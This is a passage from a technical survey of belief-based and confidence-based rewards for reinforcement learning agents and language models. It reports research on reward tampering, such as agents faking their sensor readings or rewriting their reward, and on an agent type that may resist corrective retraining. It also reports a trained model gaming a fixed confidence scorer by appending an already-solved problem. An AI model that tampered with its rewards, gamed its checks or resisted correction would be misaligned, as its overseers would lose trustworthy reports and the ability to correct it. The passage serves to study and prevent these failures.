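Designers also make agents cautious when the reward itself is uncertain. A *process reward model* is a network that scores partial solutions from a language model by estimating how likely they are to lead to a correct answer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons these scores can be wrong. The network may have had too little training, or its training data may come from a stronger language model than the one it now scores. In the second case, the scores are too high because the weaker model is less likely to complete the same partial solution correctly.

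Their method, BayesianPRM, trains several scoring networks on a shared language model and assigns each one a weight. A further network learns to predict which of them is most reliable for a given partial solution. The method then shifts the weights towards lower scores:

$$\alpha'_m\;\propto\;\alpha_m\,e^{-r_m/\beta_2},$$

where r_m is the score from network m, α_m is its weight before the shift, and a smaller β₂ means more caution. The final score is the average of the r_m with the new weights.

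If two equally weighted networks give scores of 0.9 and 0.5, their ordinary average is 0.7. With β₂ = 1, the cautious score is 0.66, close to the average minus the variance (0.04). If both networks give 0.7, the score remains 0.7. When β₂ is large, the method acts like a small variance penalty, and as β₂ approaches zero, the score approaches the worst case. The score is belief-based in the narrower sense because it is not the ordinary average under the original weights.

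Qiao and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions about images. Compared with a standard process reward model, it reduced the average squared error of the predicted probabilities by 17%. They then had a language model write 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

| Method | Correct answers, average of four sets |
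|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 51.8% |
| Most common of 16 answers | 54.3% |
| Standard process reward model | 55.0% |
| BayesianPRM without the shift to lower scores | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 56.5% |

The shift improved results on all four sets, by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. Results for the same method varied by similar amounts across three training runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Lowering every score equally would not change which answer scores highest, so any improvement must come from lowering some scores more than others.

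The shift also depends only on how much the scoring networks disagree. They all learn from the same data, so if that data comes from a stronger language model, they may overestimate a partial solution by the same amount. Because they then agree, the method leaves the inflated score unchanged.

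## Rewarding the believed state of the world to resist faked observations

Penalties for uncertainty protect an agent from errors it has not noticed, but an agent can also benefit from false readings that it causes on purpose. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination when it isn't. If the car's reward depends on the GPS reading, it gets the most reward by triggering the bug and not driving any further.

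The treasure hunter could also fake its observations by taping its own sensor. Basing its reward on its belief about the state of the world made the tape useless, provided that its model of the world included the tape.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) study the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace the world's output with anything it likes. Each action therefore consists of a program d for the box and an ordinary action for the world. If the world produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). They consider four idealised agents that have all explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists.

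The first agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ its average reward if it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1, it expects at least P per step. If it doesn't, it can expect at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without the box would give it full reward. It therefore starts using the box no later than when

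$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

This threshold is about 0.67 for an agent that honestly earns 0.5 per step, and about 0.91 for one that earns 0.9. Being good at the task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary.

A second agent has a goal it can reach only once, and each step of delay halves the reward. If three faked observations would satisfy the goal and reaching it for real takes ten actions, the agent uses the box as soon as P exceeds 2⁻⁷ (less than 1%). A third agent earns its reward by correctly predicting what it will see next, so it programs the box to produce predictable observations. Both agents blind themselves because they have to replace their observations, whereas the first agent can fake only the reward and still see everything else.

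The fourth is Orseau's original knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations it considers improbable. Since it wrote the box's program, it can't learn anything from the output about the more complex world behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal version of this agent would not consistently use the box, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They present all four results as arguments, not full proofs.

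Ring and Orseau then let the world overwrite the agent's program. If an agent has a box that supplies the maximum reward, its program is the only thing it can lose. In a simplified case, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to survive, but survival alone doesn't meet its goal, so it continues to investigate the world. They conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. However, most designers want a machine that does something other than learn.

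### Utility computed on a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) looks for a solution that works for ordinary tasks, starting from his own motives. He can't see his dogs, but he is satisfied because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Since he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they are.

His proposal for machines has two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model q of its environment, given the history h of its actions and observations. It then calculates its utility from the hidden states in that model:

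$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z),$$

where z is a possible history of hidden states. This is a plain average over the states, so it passes the linearity test. The history has to include actions, because otherwise the agent couldn't distinguish a reading that it caused from one that came from the world.

One of Hibbard's examples works like a switch that holds its position for four steps and then moves to "on" or "off" at random. The agent tries to predict the next position. It normally sees the switch, but it can also set its own observation to any value. The table compares his utility function with one based on observations.

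| The agent earns 1 if its prediction matches | Average when it watches the switch | Average when it fakes its observations |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch's position, according to its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that watches the switch is certain of its position on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. Under the first rule, the agent does better by faking observations, because it can make each one match its prediction. Under the second rule, faking only hides the switch, so the agent has to guess.

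Hibbard also proves that an agent won't use its delusion box in a harder example, where it can't see the relevant variable directly. In both examples, the agent avoids the box because it needs accurate observations to achieve high utility. An agent with a perfect model of a deterministic world, however, can predict everything without observations, so using the box would neither help nor hurt it. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents.

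Using only the most probable model can make the agent overconfident. Suppose the treasure hunter assigns a 60% probability to its sensor being perfect and 40% to its readings being random. After a reading of "left", Hibbard's agent uses only the perfect-sensor model, so it assigns a probability of 1 to the treasure being on the left. Averaging over both models gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The designer also has to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests descriptions that the agent can later match to something in the model, such as a named person and that person's health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep learning. A wrong match could be worse. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair, and a model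 that poor causes an agent more immediate problems than the delusion box does.

### A camera covered in fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues call Hibbard's approach *belief-based rewards* and illustrate it with a small gridworld. An agent can push a diamond or a rock into a goal area, and the designer wants only the diamond there. The agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area.

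Two special squares let the agent tamper with its view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible squares, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear. An agent that maximises observed reward fills its view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area, although the world contains only one real diamond.

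Now suppose the reward depends on the agent's belief about where the real diamond is. Before looking, the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the diamond is on a particular goal square. With a clean lens, seeing a diamond there would raise this to 100%. If a fake diamond covers that part of the view, the agent sees a diamond whether or not the real one is there, so its belief stays at 10%. The fake earns the agent no extra reward and hides whether the real diamond is there.

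An agent that hasn't yet learned what the special squares do could mistake a fake diamond for a real one, and a reward based on its belief may then encourage it to collect more fakes. But the agent has evidence to learn the difference from, because a fake follows it around while a real diamond stays where it is.

Everitt and colleagues explain why a learned model would keep track of the real diamond. They assume that the model learns to predict future observations. Because the agent can clear its lens, the real diamond's position affects what it may see later, so the model must store that position to predict well. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the real position might never affect another observation, and storing it would then not improve the model's predictions.

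The reward could also depend on the entire history of actions and observations. If a fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, the designer can reward exactly that sequence. In the gridworld, the agent would earn a reward only if it took one step up and one to the right and then stopped. This prevents tampering, but a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly.

A reward function defined on the agent's history can express anything that one defined on its belief can, because the agent computes its belief from the history. The belief is more practical to use because it summarizes the history much more briefly and already contains what the agent uses to plan. Everitt and colleagues leave open which kind of reward would be easier to design or train.

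### When an update changes the goal

The reward function receives a belief as a list of numbers and must interpret each one correctly. Suppose the list (0.9, 0.1) means that the diamond is in the goal area with 90% probability, and the reward is the first number. The designer retrains the agent's predictive model, and the new version happens to store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1 although nothing in the world has changed. The agent can now earn more by pushing the diamond out of the goal area.

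A designer who writes the belief by hand can avoid this problem by giving each state a permanent label. But in a method such as VariBAD, training determines what the numbers mean, and further training could change that meaning. A reward for certainty alone would not be affected by this particular swap, since both lists have an entropy of 0.47 bits, but it would be no use to someone who wants the diamond in a particular place.

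Everitt and colleagues call an agent *time-inconsistent* if its preferred plan can change in this way, and they describe two ways such an agent might plan. They draw a diagram for each, with arrows showing which variables can influence others. The agent can have a reason to influence the predictive model only if a chain of arrows leads from an action through the model to the agent's present objective, and even then it may not have one.

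A *TI-considering* agent takes future changes in its goal into account. It expects that after the update it will push the diamond away, which is bad according to its present reward. According to Claim 8 in the paper, such an agent may therefore have an incentive to preserve its predictive model. It might resist even retraining that would correct its mistakes. The agent could also protect its goal by making sure the reward function receives a matching update.

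A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current model would choose all its future actions. When the update arrives, the agent starts planning with the new model. If the designer also makes the agent assume that its later selves won't use their new models as evidence about the world, it has no reason to influence those models (Claim 9).

Under Claim 9, the agent's goal can still change. In the example, a TI-ignoring agent would push the diamond towards the goal area, accept the update, and then push the diamond away again. The designer can retrain this agent without resistance, but has to check the reward function after each update. A TI-considering agent might prevent this accident, but might also prevent a necessary correction.

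### What the agent's beliefs must reveal

Both claims assume that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption would fail if, for example, warehouse staff read a robot's map and moved boxes according to it. The robot might then benefit from changing its map to get the staff to move the boxes.

A reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. If it treats an unusual belief as a sign of success, the agent can earn a reward by getting into a situation that produces that belief. Everitt and colleagues say that a TI-ignoring agent's beliefs are interpretable "at least in principle", because the agent doesn't tamper with the model that produces them, but a designer may still not know how to interpret them.

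Finally, the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it is making progress. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the reward function could give reward only when success is clear, which would encourage the agent to check whether it has succeeded. But some rewards of this kind can also discourage checking. Suppose the reward is 1 if the agent assigns at least a 95% probability to the diamond being in the goal area, and 0 otherwise. At 90%, the agent has a reason to look, because a clear view would raise its expected reward from 0 to 0.9. At 96%, it already receives 1, and a clear view would lower its expected reward to 0.96, so it has a reason not to look.

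The designer can avoid this with a convex reward, such as one that stays at zero up to 95% and then rises in a straight line to 1 at 100%. An agent at 96% would earn 0.2 without looking and expect 0.96 with a clear view. By Jensen's inequality, information that doesn't affect the diamond can never lower the expected value of such a reward.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, similarly distinguishes a person's condition from reports about it. In a small simulated world, a neural network has to bring people water without harming them. It judges harm by changes in the recipient's condition, not by a token of thanks or another report. A "witness", which can be a sensor or another network, makes that condition visible. Networks with the full set of protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, but trials with a falsified witness show that the method depends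 on the witness being reliable.

### Rewriting the reward itself

A belief-based reward removes the benefit of faking the input to a reward function, but the agent might still benefit from changing the function itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) analyses an agent that plans with beliefs about the hidden state and has an action that sets every future reward to the maximum. Under the paper's assumptions, this action is strictly better than any plan without tampering. This also holds if the agent plans with its whole history instead of its belief.

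To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues make the agent judge every possible future with its current reward function. If the agent changed the function so that it always gave the maximum, the current function would still count no diamonds in the goal area. They combine this method with belief-based rewards to address both tampering with the reward function and faking observations. Hibbard's agents also judge future outcomes by their present utility functions. He proves that they won't replace these functions, assuming that the environment cannot read or alter the agents' programs and that the agents make a replacement only if it is a strict improvement.

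Everitt and colleagues do not test any of this in experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the usual theory places the source of reward outside the agent's environment, although the computer that stores the reward is part of the real world. It also cites evidence that advanced AI systems can carry out weak forms of reward tampering in artificial test scenarios.

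### Agents that gain by staying uncertain

Faked observations don't help an agent if its reward is convex or linear in its belief and its model is correct. With other reward functions, the agent can get more reward by remaining ignorant. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) shows this in an exploration experiment.

A designer may want an agent to spread its time as evenly as possible over the states of its environment. For example, a rescue robot has to cover unfamiliar ground in search of an injured person. If d(s) is the share of its time spent in state s, the robot should maximise the entropy of d. But the robot doesn't know exactly where it is, so it can't calculate d exactly. If the designer rewards varied observations instead, the robot can earn the reward by standing still and turning its camera in every direction.

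(Varied observations are sometimes a good enough substitute. In *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (2024), a companion paper, the same researchers derive limits on the error from properties of the sensors, and use those properties to correct the reward.)

The alternative method draws a state at random from the robot's belief bₜ at each step t and rewards the entropy of the resulting list of states. Suppose the robot stands still in one of four rooms, and its belief gives each room equal probability. It has visited only one room, so the true entropy is zero, but in a long episode the entropy of the states drawn from its belief approaches 2 bits, the maximum. Zamboni and colleagues call this *hallucination*.

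The robot's belief is correct at every step, since each room does have a 25% probability. The error comes from drawing each state separately, as if the robot could jump between rooms. If the designer instead drew whole paths from an exact belief about the robot's path, each drawn path would stay in a single room and have an entropy of zero.

Zamboni and colleagues limit the possible error using the probability p that the drawn states are at least as spread out as the true path. If there are S states and the true path has entropy H, the average entropy J̃ of the drawn states is at most p log S + (1 − p)H. Rearranging this gives

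$$H\ge\frac{\tilde J-p\log S}{1-p}.$$

On a grid of 36 squares, the highest possible entropy is about 3.58, using natural logarithms. If J̃ is 3, the true entropy is at least 2.99 when p is 0.02, but the lower bound drops to 0.67 when p is 0.8.

Their correction subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\tilde J_\rho=\tilde J-\rho\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t H(b_t)\Big].$$

The reason this helps is clearest in a long episode of T steps, where the entropy of the drawn states is close to that of the average belief b̄. This entropy has two parts:

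$$H(\bar b)=\frac1T\sum_t H(b_t)+\frac1T\sum_t D(b_t\Vert\bar b).$$

The first part is the robot's average uncertainty, and the second measures how much its beliefs differ over time. The robot that stands still gets its full 2 bits from the first part, while a robot that divides its time equally between the four rooms and always knows where it is gets its 2 bits from the second. If ρ is 1/T, the penalty removes only the first part. But a robot that visits every room without ever knowing where it is would then get no reward for exploring. A larger penalty could also make a rescue robot avoid places where it can't determine its position, even if the injured person might be there.

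Zamboni and colleagues tested these rewards on small grids, some divided into four identical rooms. In some tests the agent saw its position with random errors, and in others it saw only which room or which half of the grid it was in. They scored every agent by the entropy of its true positions, averaged over 16 runs.

With good observations and reliable movements, all the rewards worked about equally well. As the observations got worse, the agent rewarded for varied observations did much worse, while the agents rewarded through their beliefs were affected less. Adding the penalty always led to either faster learning or a better final result. In one test with unreliable movements, the agent without the penalty hallucinated severely. With the penalty, the agent's true exploration improved as its uncertainty fell. Training directly on the true positions worked best in most cases, but it requires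 a simulator in which the designer can see them.

These agents all had exact beliefs, so hallucination doesn't require a mistaken model. In a second set of tests, Zamboni and colleagues added random errors to the beliefs. With small errors, performance stayed close to that of agents with exact beliefs, and agents with the penalty were considerably more robust as the errors grew. The tests didn't include the consistent mistakes that a learned belief model can make. An agent could learn where these mistakes occur, unlike random errors, and return to the situations in which they increase its reward.

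## Rewarding language models according to beliefs

A language model writes text by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one of them. It doesn't store an explicit belief about the world, so a designer who wants to reward its beliefs needs a substitute. There are three main options:

- The probabilities the model gives to its answers. Anyone who can run the model can compute them, but they also reflect uncertainty about wording. *Semantic entropy* reduces this problem by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing.
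- A belief the model states in words, such as "80% sure". Users can read it and compare it with the outcome, but the model may act against it.
- The exact posterior, computed by a simulator that knows the rules of the task. This is what the evidence supports, whatever the model itself believes.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that token entropy, semantic entropy and stated confidence can rank a model's outputs in different orders.

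The usual alternative is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's beliefs. A common learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

### Checking actions against an exact posterior

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, study agents that answer too soon. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and a model that can read images lifts cups until it is ready to name one. Suppose it has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3. The red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4, so the agent should lift another cup. Untrained models often wrote that several cups were still possible, but then guessed. RLVR does little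 to discourage this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer found by careful search.

Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), has the simulator compute the posterior before every step. Observations in these tasks are not random, so each one simply rules out some targets. If Cₜ is the set of hidden targets θ that fit every observation so far, and p₀ is the prior, the posterior is

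$$b_t(\theta)=\frac{p_0(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'\in C_t}p_0(\theta')}\quad\text{for }\theta\in C_t,$$

and zero for every other target.

A *teacher* policy π* then plans ahead from this posterior. It values an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, and a further step by the average value of the beliefs that could follow. Delay lowers both values slightly. The teacher also takes account of how accurate the agent's answers have been, and asks for more evidence where they are unreliable. The reward for an action u is

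$$R_{\text{action}}=\log\pi^*(u\mid b_t).$$

In the example, lifting cup 2 scores 0.00 and naming cup 4 scores −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is there. Once the agent knows the answer, another lift incurs only a small penalty for delay. This reward fails the linearity test because the agent receives that penalty when it is certain of either cup, but no penalty when it considers the two equally likely. No average over states can reproduce this.

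Training samples several possible turns from the same history and compares them only with each other, so the agent can't benefit from steering towards beliefs that make high rewards easy to get.

### Why a log score alone teaches hedging

Before each action, the agent writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The action term never reads this line, but Sin and colleagues also tested an optional term that does. It treats the line as a distribution b_β that gives equal probability to every answer named, and starts from the log score

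$$S=\sum_y b(y)\log b_\beta(y),$$

with a fixed penalty −m in place of the logarithm of zero. Their published scores for the cups imply that m is 50, which gives the following values.

| Belief line | Log score | Charge for answers already ruled out | Score of the action the line implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2 and 4 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| All four cups | −1.39 | −25 | 0 |
| Cup 4 | −25 | 0 | −7.42 |

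Under the log score alone, leaving out a possible cup lowers the score far more than naming two impossible ones. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 3% chance that it misread cup 1, in which case three cups would be equally likely. Naming cup 1 lowers the score by 0.41 if the agent read it correctly and raises the score by 16 if it did not, so naming the cup raises the score on average. A logarithmic scoring rule rewards honesty when the agent can report any distribution, but here the agent can only name a set, so it cannot express a 3% doubt.

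Sin and colleagues therefore give full weight to the action the line implies. They give the log score and the penalty for ruled-out answers a small weight, which the published scores imply is 0.1. With these weights, the three lines score −0.07, −2.64 and −9.92.

### What the agents learned

They trained three models on a set of games called HiddenGames and also tested them on two benchmarks that were not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small window. RoboQuest is a set of simulated kitchen tasks with no exact posterior. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended with a correct answer, averaged over the three models.

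| Method | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| Untrained, with a belief line | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| GRPO, reward for the final answer | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Final answer plus a judge of stated beliefs | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| RLVB, action term only | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

RLVB improved every model on every benchmark. The gains on RoboQuest show that the training can carry over to tasks where nobody can compute the posterior. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because RLVB also compares several turns from each history and, early in training, sometimes replaces the agent's action with the teacher's.

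The ablations are better evidence about the reward. These runs used one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and a smaller set of sampled histories.

| Reward during training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a belief line | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Action term | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Action and belief terms | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Belief term only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

Adding the belief term made this model's stated beliefs more accurate, but the agent then relied on them too readily. On HiddenGames, when its stated belief named a single answer, the agent gave an answer 98% of the time if the evidence supported only one and 95% if several remained possible. Without the belief term, these figures were 83% and 44%.

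Most of the improvement came from agents waiting for more evidence before answering. When the evidence was insufficient and the belief line still named several answers, untrained agents answered on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark, while RLVB agents answered on 0.1% to 2.2%. Training did not make individual steps more informative or belief lines consistently more accurate. On HiddenGames, Sin and colleagues attribute a gain of 26.7 percentage points to answering with more evidence and a loss of 8.5 points to less accurate answers at the same level of evidence.

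An exact posterior doesn't guarantee that the agent reads its evidence correctly. Even when the evidence on HiddenGames was sufficient, only 66% of RLVB's answers were right. In Minesweeper, the agents often kept taking steps that revealed nothing and ended without an answer. A useless step earns almost the same reward as the best one, since both avoid the large penalty for guessing.

In the method with a judge, the reward checks a belief against the truth instead of the evidence. The judge, another language model, has the hidden answer and marks the agent's claims against it. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) uses a similar reward, which gives half credit for a true claim with the wrong certainty label. If the score is the share of claims that are true and two cups remain, naming both earns 1/2. Guessing one earns 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2 if the cups are equally likely. If one cup has a 60% chance,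 guessing it earns 0.6 on average, so the reward favours guessing over naming both.

### Rewarding a shift towards the correct answer

Often the designer knows the correct answer but can't compute a posterior. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, train models to play 20 Questions in this situation. After each question, they measure the probability bₜ that the model gives to the secret word. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, rewards a rise in this probability:

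$$r_t=r_{\text{end}}+\lambda\max\!\left(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\right)+r_p,$$

where r_end rewards winning the game and r_p penalises repeated questions, wasted turns and bad formatting. The idea is older: *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) had already rewarded questions for improving a model's predictions of the true state.

If the model updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule from a correct prior, the average of log(bₜ/bₜ₋₁) would equal the expected information gain. If the model is wrong, the two can differ, because a shift towards a wrong answer lowers bₜ. Without the cut-off at zero, the terms over a whole game would sum to log b_N − log b₀, as in potential-based shaping without discounting.

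The cut-off removes both properties. If the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.4, the agent gets a reward of log 4 (about 1.39) for the recovery and no penalty for the fall. Auzina and colleagues kept the cut-off because large negative rewards made training unstable. They got the best results with λ = 0.1, and training collapsed when λ was 0.5 or more.

With this reward, a model with 4 billion parameters won 34% of its games, compared with 13% before reinforcement learning and 24% with StarPO, which uses an ordinary reward for the whole game. A model with 1.7 billion parameters won 25%, compared with 10% before reinforcement learning and 17% with StarPO. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger but had no training for this game, won 14%. The 4-billion-parameter model's rate of solving murder mysteries on the first attempt was also 28.5 percentage points higher than the StarPO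 model's.

Some of the benefit may come from giving each question its own reward, because StarPO gives every turn in a game the same credit. Auzina and colleagues also point out that a single reference answer may not suit tasks with several good solutions.

### Paying for accurate confidence

RLVR can make a model more confident even in its mistakes. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at important tokens during training with a reward for correctness alone. Entropy fell for both correct and incorrect attempts but fell further for incorrect ones, so the model ended up more confident when it was wrong.

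Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their reward, used in a method called RLCR, is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best report is q = p, and the expected reward is then

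$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to give a worse answer just to make its confidence easier to judge. With the Brier score alone, it would have such a reason, because a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues note that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had this weakness.

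They also show that adding the reward for correctness doesn't fix the problem if the scoring rule is logarithmic. The expected reward for an honest report is then

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Suppose a language model receives 1 for a correct answer, plus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome (right or wrong). If it reports its confidence accurately, its expected reward is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong and −0.19 for one with a 50% chance of being right. The model would therefore do better to give a deliberately wrong answer unless its best answer had at least about a 65% chance of being right. A bounded rule such as the Brier score avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

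Damani and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. On questions like those in training, the error was 0.03 for RLCR and 0.37 for RLVR, with accuracies of 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other datasets, the error was 0.21 for RLCR, 0.46 for RLVR, and 0.40 for the original model.

Asking the RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. The model trained with the reward still had a large error of 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

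### Rewarding confidence without a correct answer

Other methods need no correct answers at all. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, propose Intuitor, which rewards *self-certainty*. For a response of T tokens, this is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D(U\Vert p_t),$$

where pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token equal probability. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) instead rewards low entropy:

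$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t).$$

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) minimises semantic entropy, so the model isn't rewarded for settling on a particular wording. Some methods don't use reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes one that lowers entropy while the model answers, without changing its parameters.

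Early results were encouraging. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with Intuitor on mathematics problems without their answers raised its score on a mathematics test from 54.4% to 61.2%, while GRPO with correct answers raised it to 63.6%. On a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 8.5%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* also reports gains across several model families. But some of the largest were in models that started near zero because they often failed to follow instructions, so those gains may not reflect better reasoning.

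A model can improve this way without learning anything new. Suppose it answers each of six questions correctly 60% of the time, and each of four others correctly 20% of the time, usually giving the same wrong answer. Its average score is 44%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, it always gets the first six right and the other four wrong, and scores 60%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this *sharpening* and argue that all rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement converge towards it. The simplest case has an exact solution. Let π₀ be the original model, fixed during training. If the reward for an answer y is log π₀(y), and a penalty β·D(π‖π₀) limits how far the new model π can move, the best new model satisfies

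$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.5, the probabilities of two answers move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.77 and 0.23, regardless of which answer is correct. The method therefore helps only if the model already tends to be more confident in correct answers. He et al. found that performance rose and then fell with every method they tested, and that the timing depended mainly on the original model.

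*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the fall clearly in programming. The researchers, two of whom also helped develop Intuitor, compared four confidence rewards with GRPO, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows the state of training after 100 steps.

| | GRPO with correct outcomes | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|
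| Response length (tokens) | about 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Uncertainty about the tokens chosen | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Density of reasoning words | 11.4 | 4.2 to 5.3 |

Responses were about 7,300 tokens long at step 10, but the models then learned to give short answers, which made high confidence easier to reach, and stopped working through problems. The entropy reward briefly did better than GRPO, reaching 16.6% at step 30 compared with GRPO's 15.4% at step 100, but it lost this lead. With self-certainty, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200.

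Zhao and colleagues reported that training was stable with self-certainty but collapsed with entropy minimisation. Their training run on programming lasted 50 steps and penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, while Jin and colleagues trained for longer without that penalty, which may explain their different results.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models could exploit a fixed scorer. When the original model scored confidence throughout training, the model being trained learned to append an extra problem that it had already solved, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this. However, Jin and colleagues' results show that an updated scorer can still become overconfident together with the model.

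### One unsupported guess under each reward

The treasure hunter with the entropy reward could become certain only through observations, even when its sensor was broken. Training a language model changes its probabilities directly, so rewarding confidence can make the model more confident without any observation.

Suppose cups 2 and 4 are equally likely, and a model becomes 95% confident in cup 4 without new evidence. The table shows how its reward changes compared with staying at 50%. For RLVB, the comparison is with lifting another cup. Rewards are averaged over the two possible locations and use natural logarithms.

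| Reward | What the reward checks against | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| RLVB, if the model then answers | The exact posterior | −7.42 |
| RLCR, if the model then answers | Whether the answer is right | −0.20 |
| ΔBelief without the cut-off, before weighting | The known answer | −0.83 |
| ΔBelief with the cut-off, before weighting | The known answer | +0.32 |
| Low entropy | Nothing outside the model | +0.49 |

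RLVB penalises the guess every time. RLCR, and ΔBelief without the cut-off, reward it when it happens to be right but penalise it more heavily when it is wrong. With the cut-off, ΔBelief can still withhold a reward based on the known answer but no longer imposes a penalty, so only the separate reward for winning the game discourages false confidence. The entropy reward is the same whether or not the cylinder is under cup 4.

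Confidence rewards can still be useful for short periods. He and colleagues found that training on small, specialised datasets could avoid collapse, and Jin and colleagues suggest using these rewards only early in training. But when Jin and colleagues switched to GRPO after training with confidence rewards, the results were no better than using GRPO from the beginning. He and colleagues also tested rewards based on checking the model's answers, for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Such a check can reject a confident mistake without a human-written answer, and in their preliminary tests performance kept improving without the same collapse.

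## Exploration, caution and reward maximisation compared

The table compares the main version of each of the seven formulations, from the ρPOMDP to RLVB, which trains language models against an exact posterior.

| Formulation | What the belief is about | What the reward depends on | Role of the reward | Does the agent foresee changes in its belief? | Does the reward fade with learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
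| ρPOMDP | A hidden state | Usually certainty, such as low entropy | Whole objective, or added to a task reward | Yes | No, it is highest at certainty |
| Variance bonus | Rewards and transitions | Standard deviation of the belief | Bonus | No | Yes |
| HyperX | Which task the agent faces | New pairs of state and belief, and errors in the belief model | Bonus during training | It can learn to, because its policy receives the belief | Yes, and the designer also anneals it |
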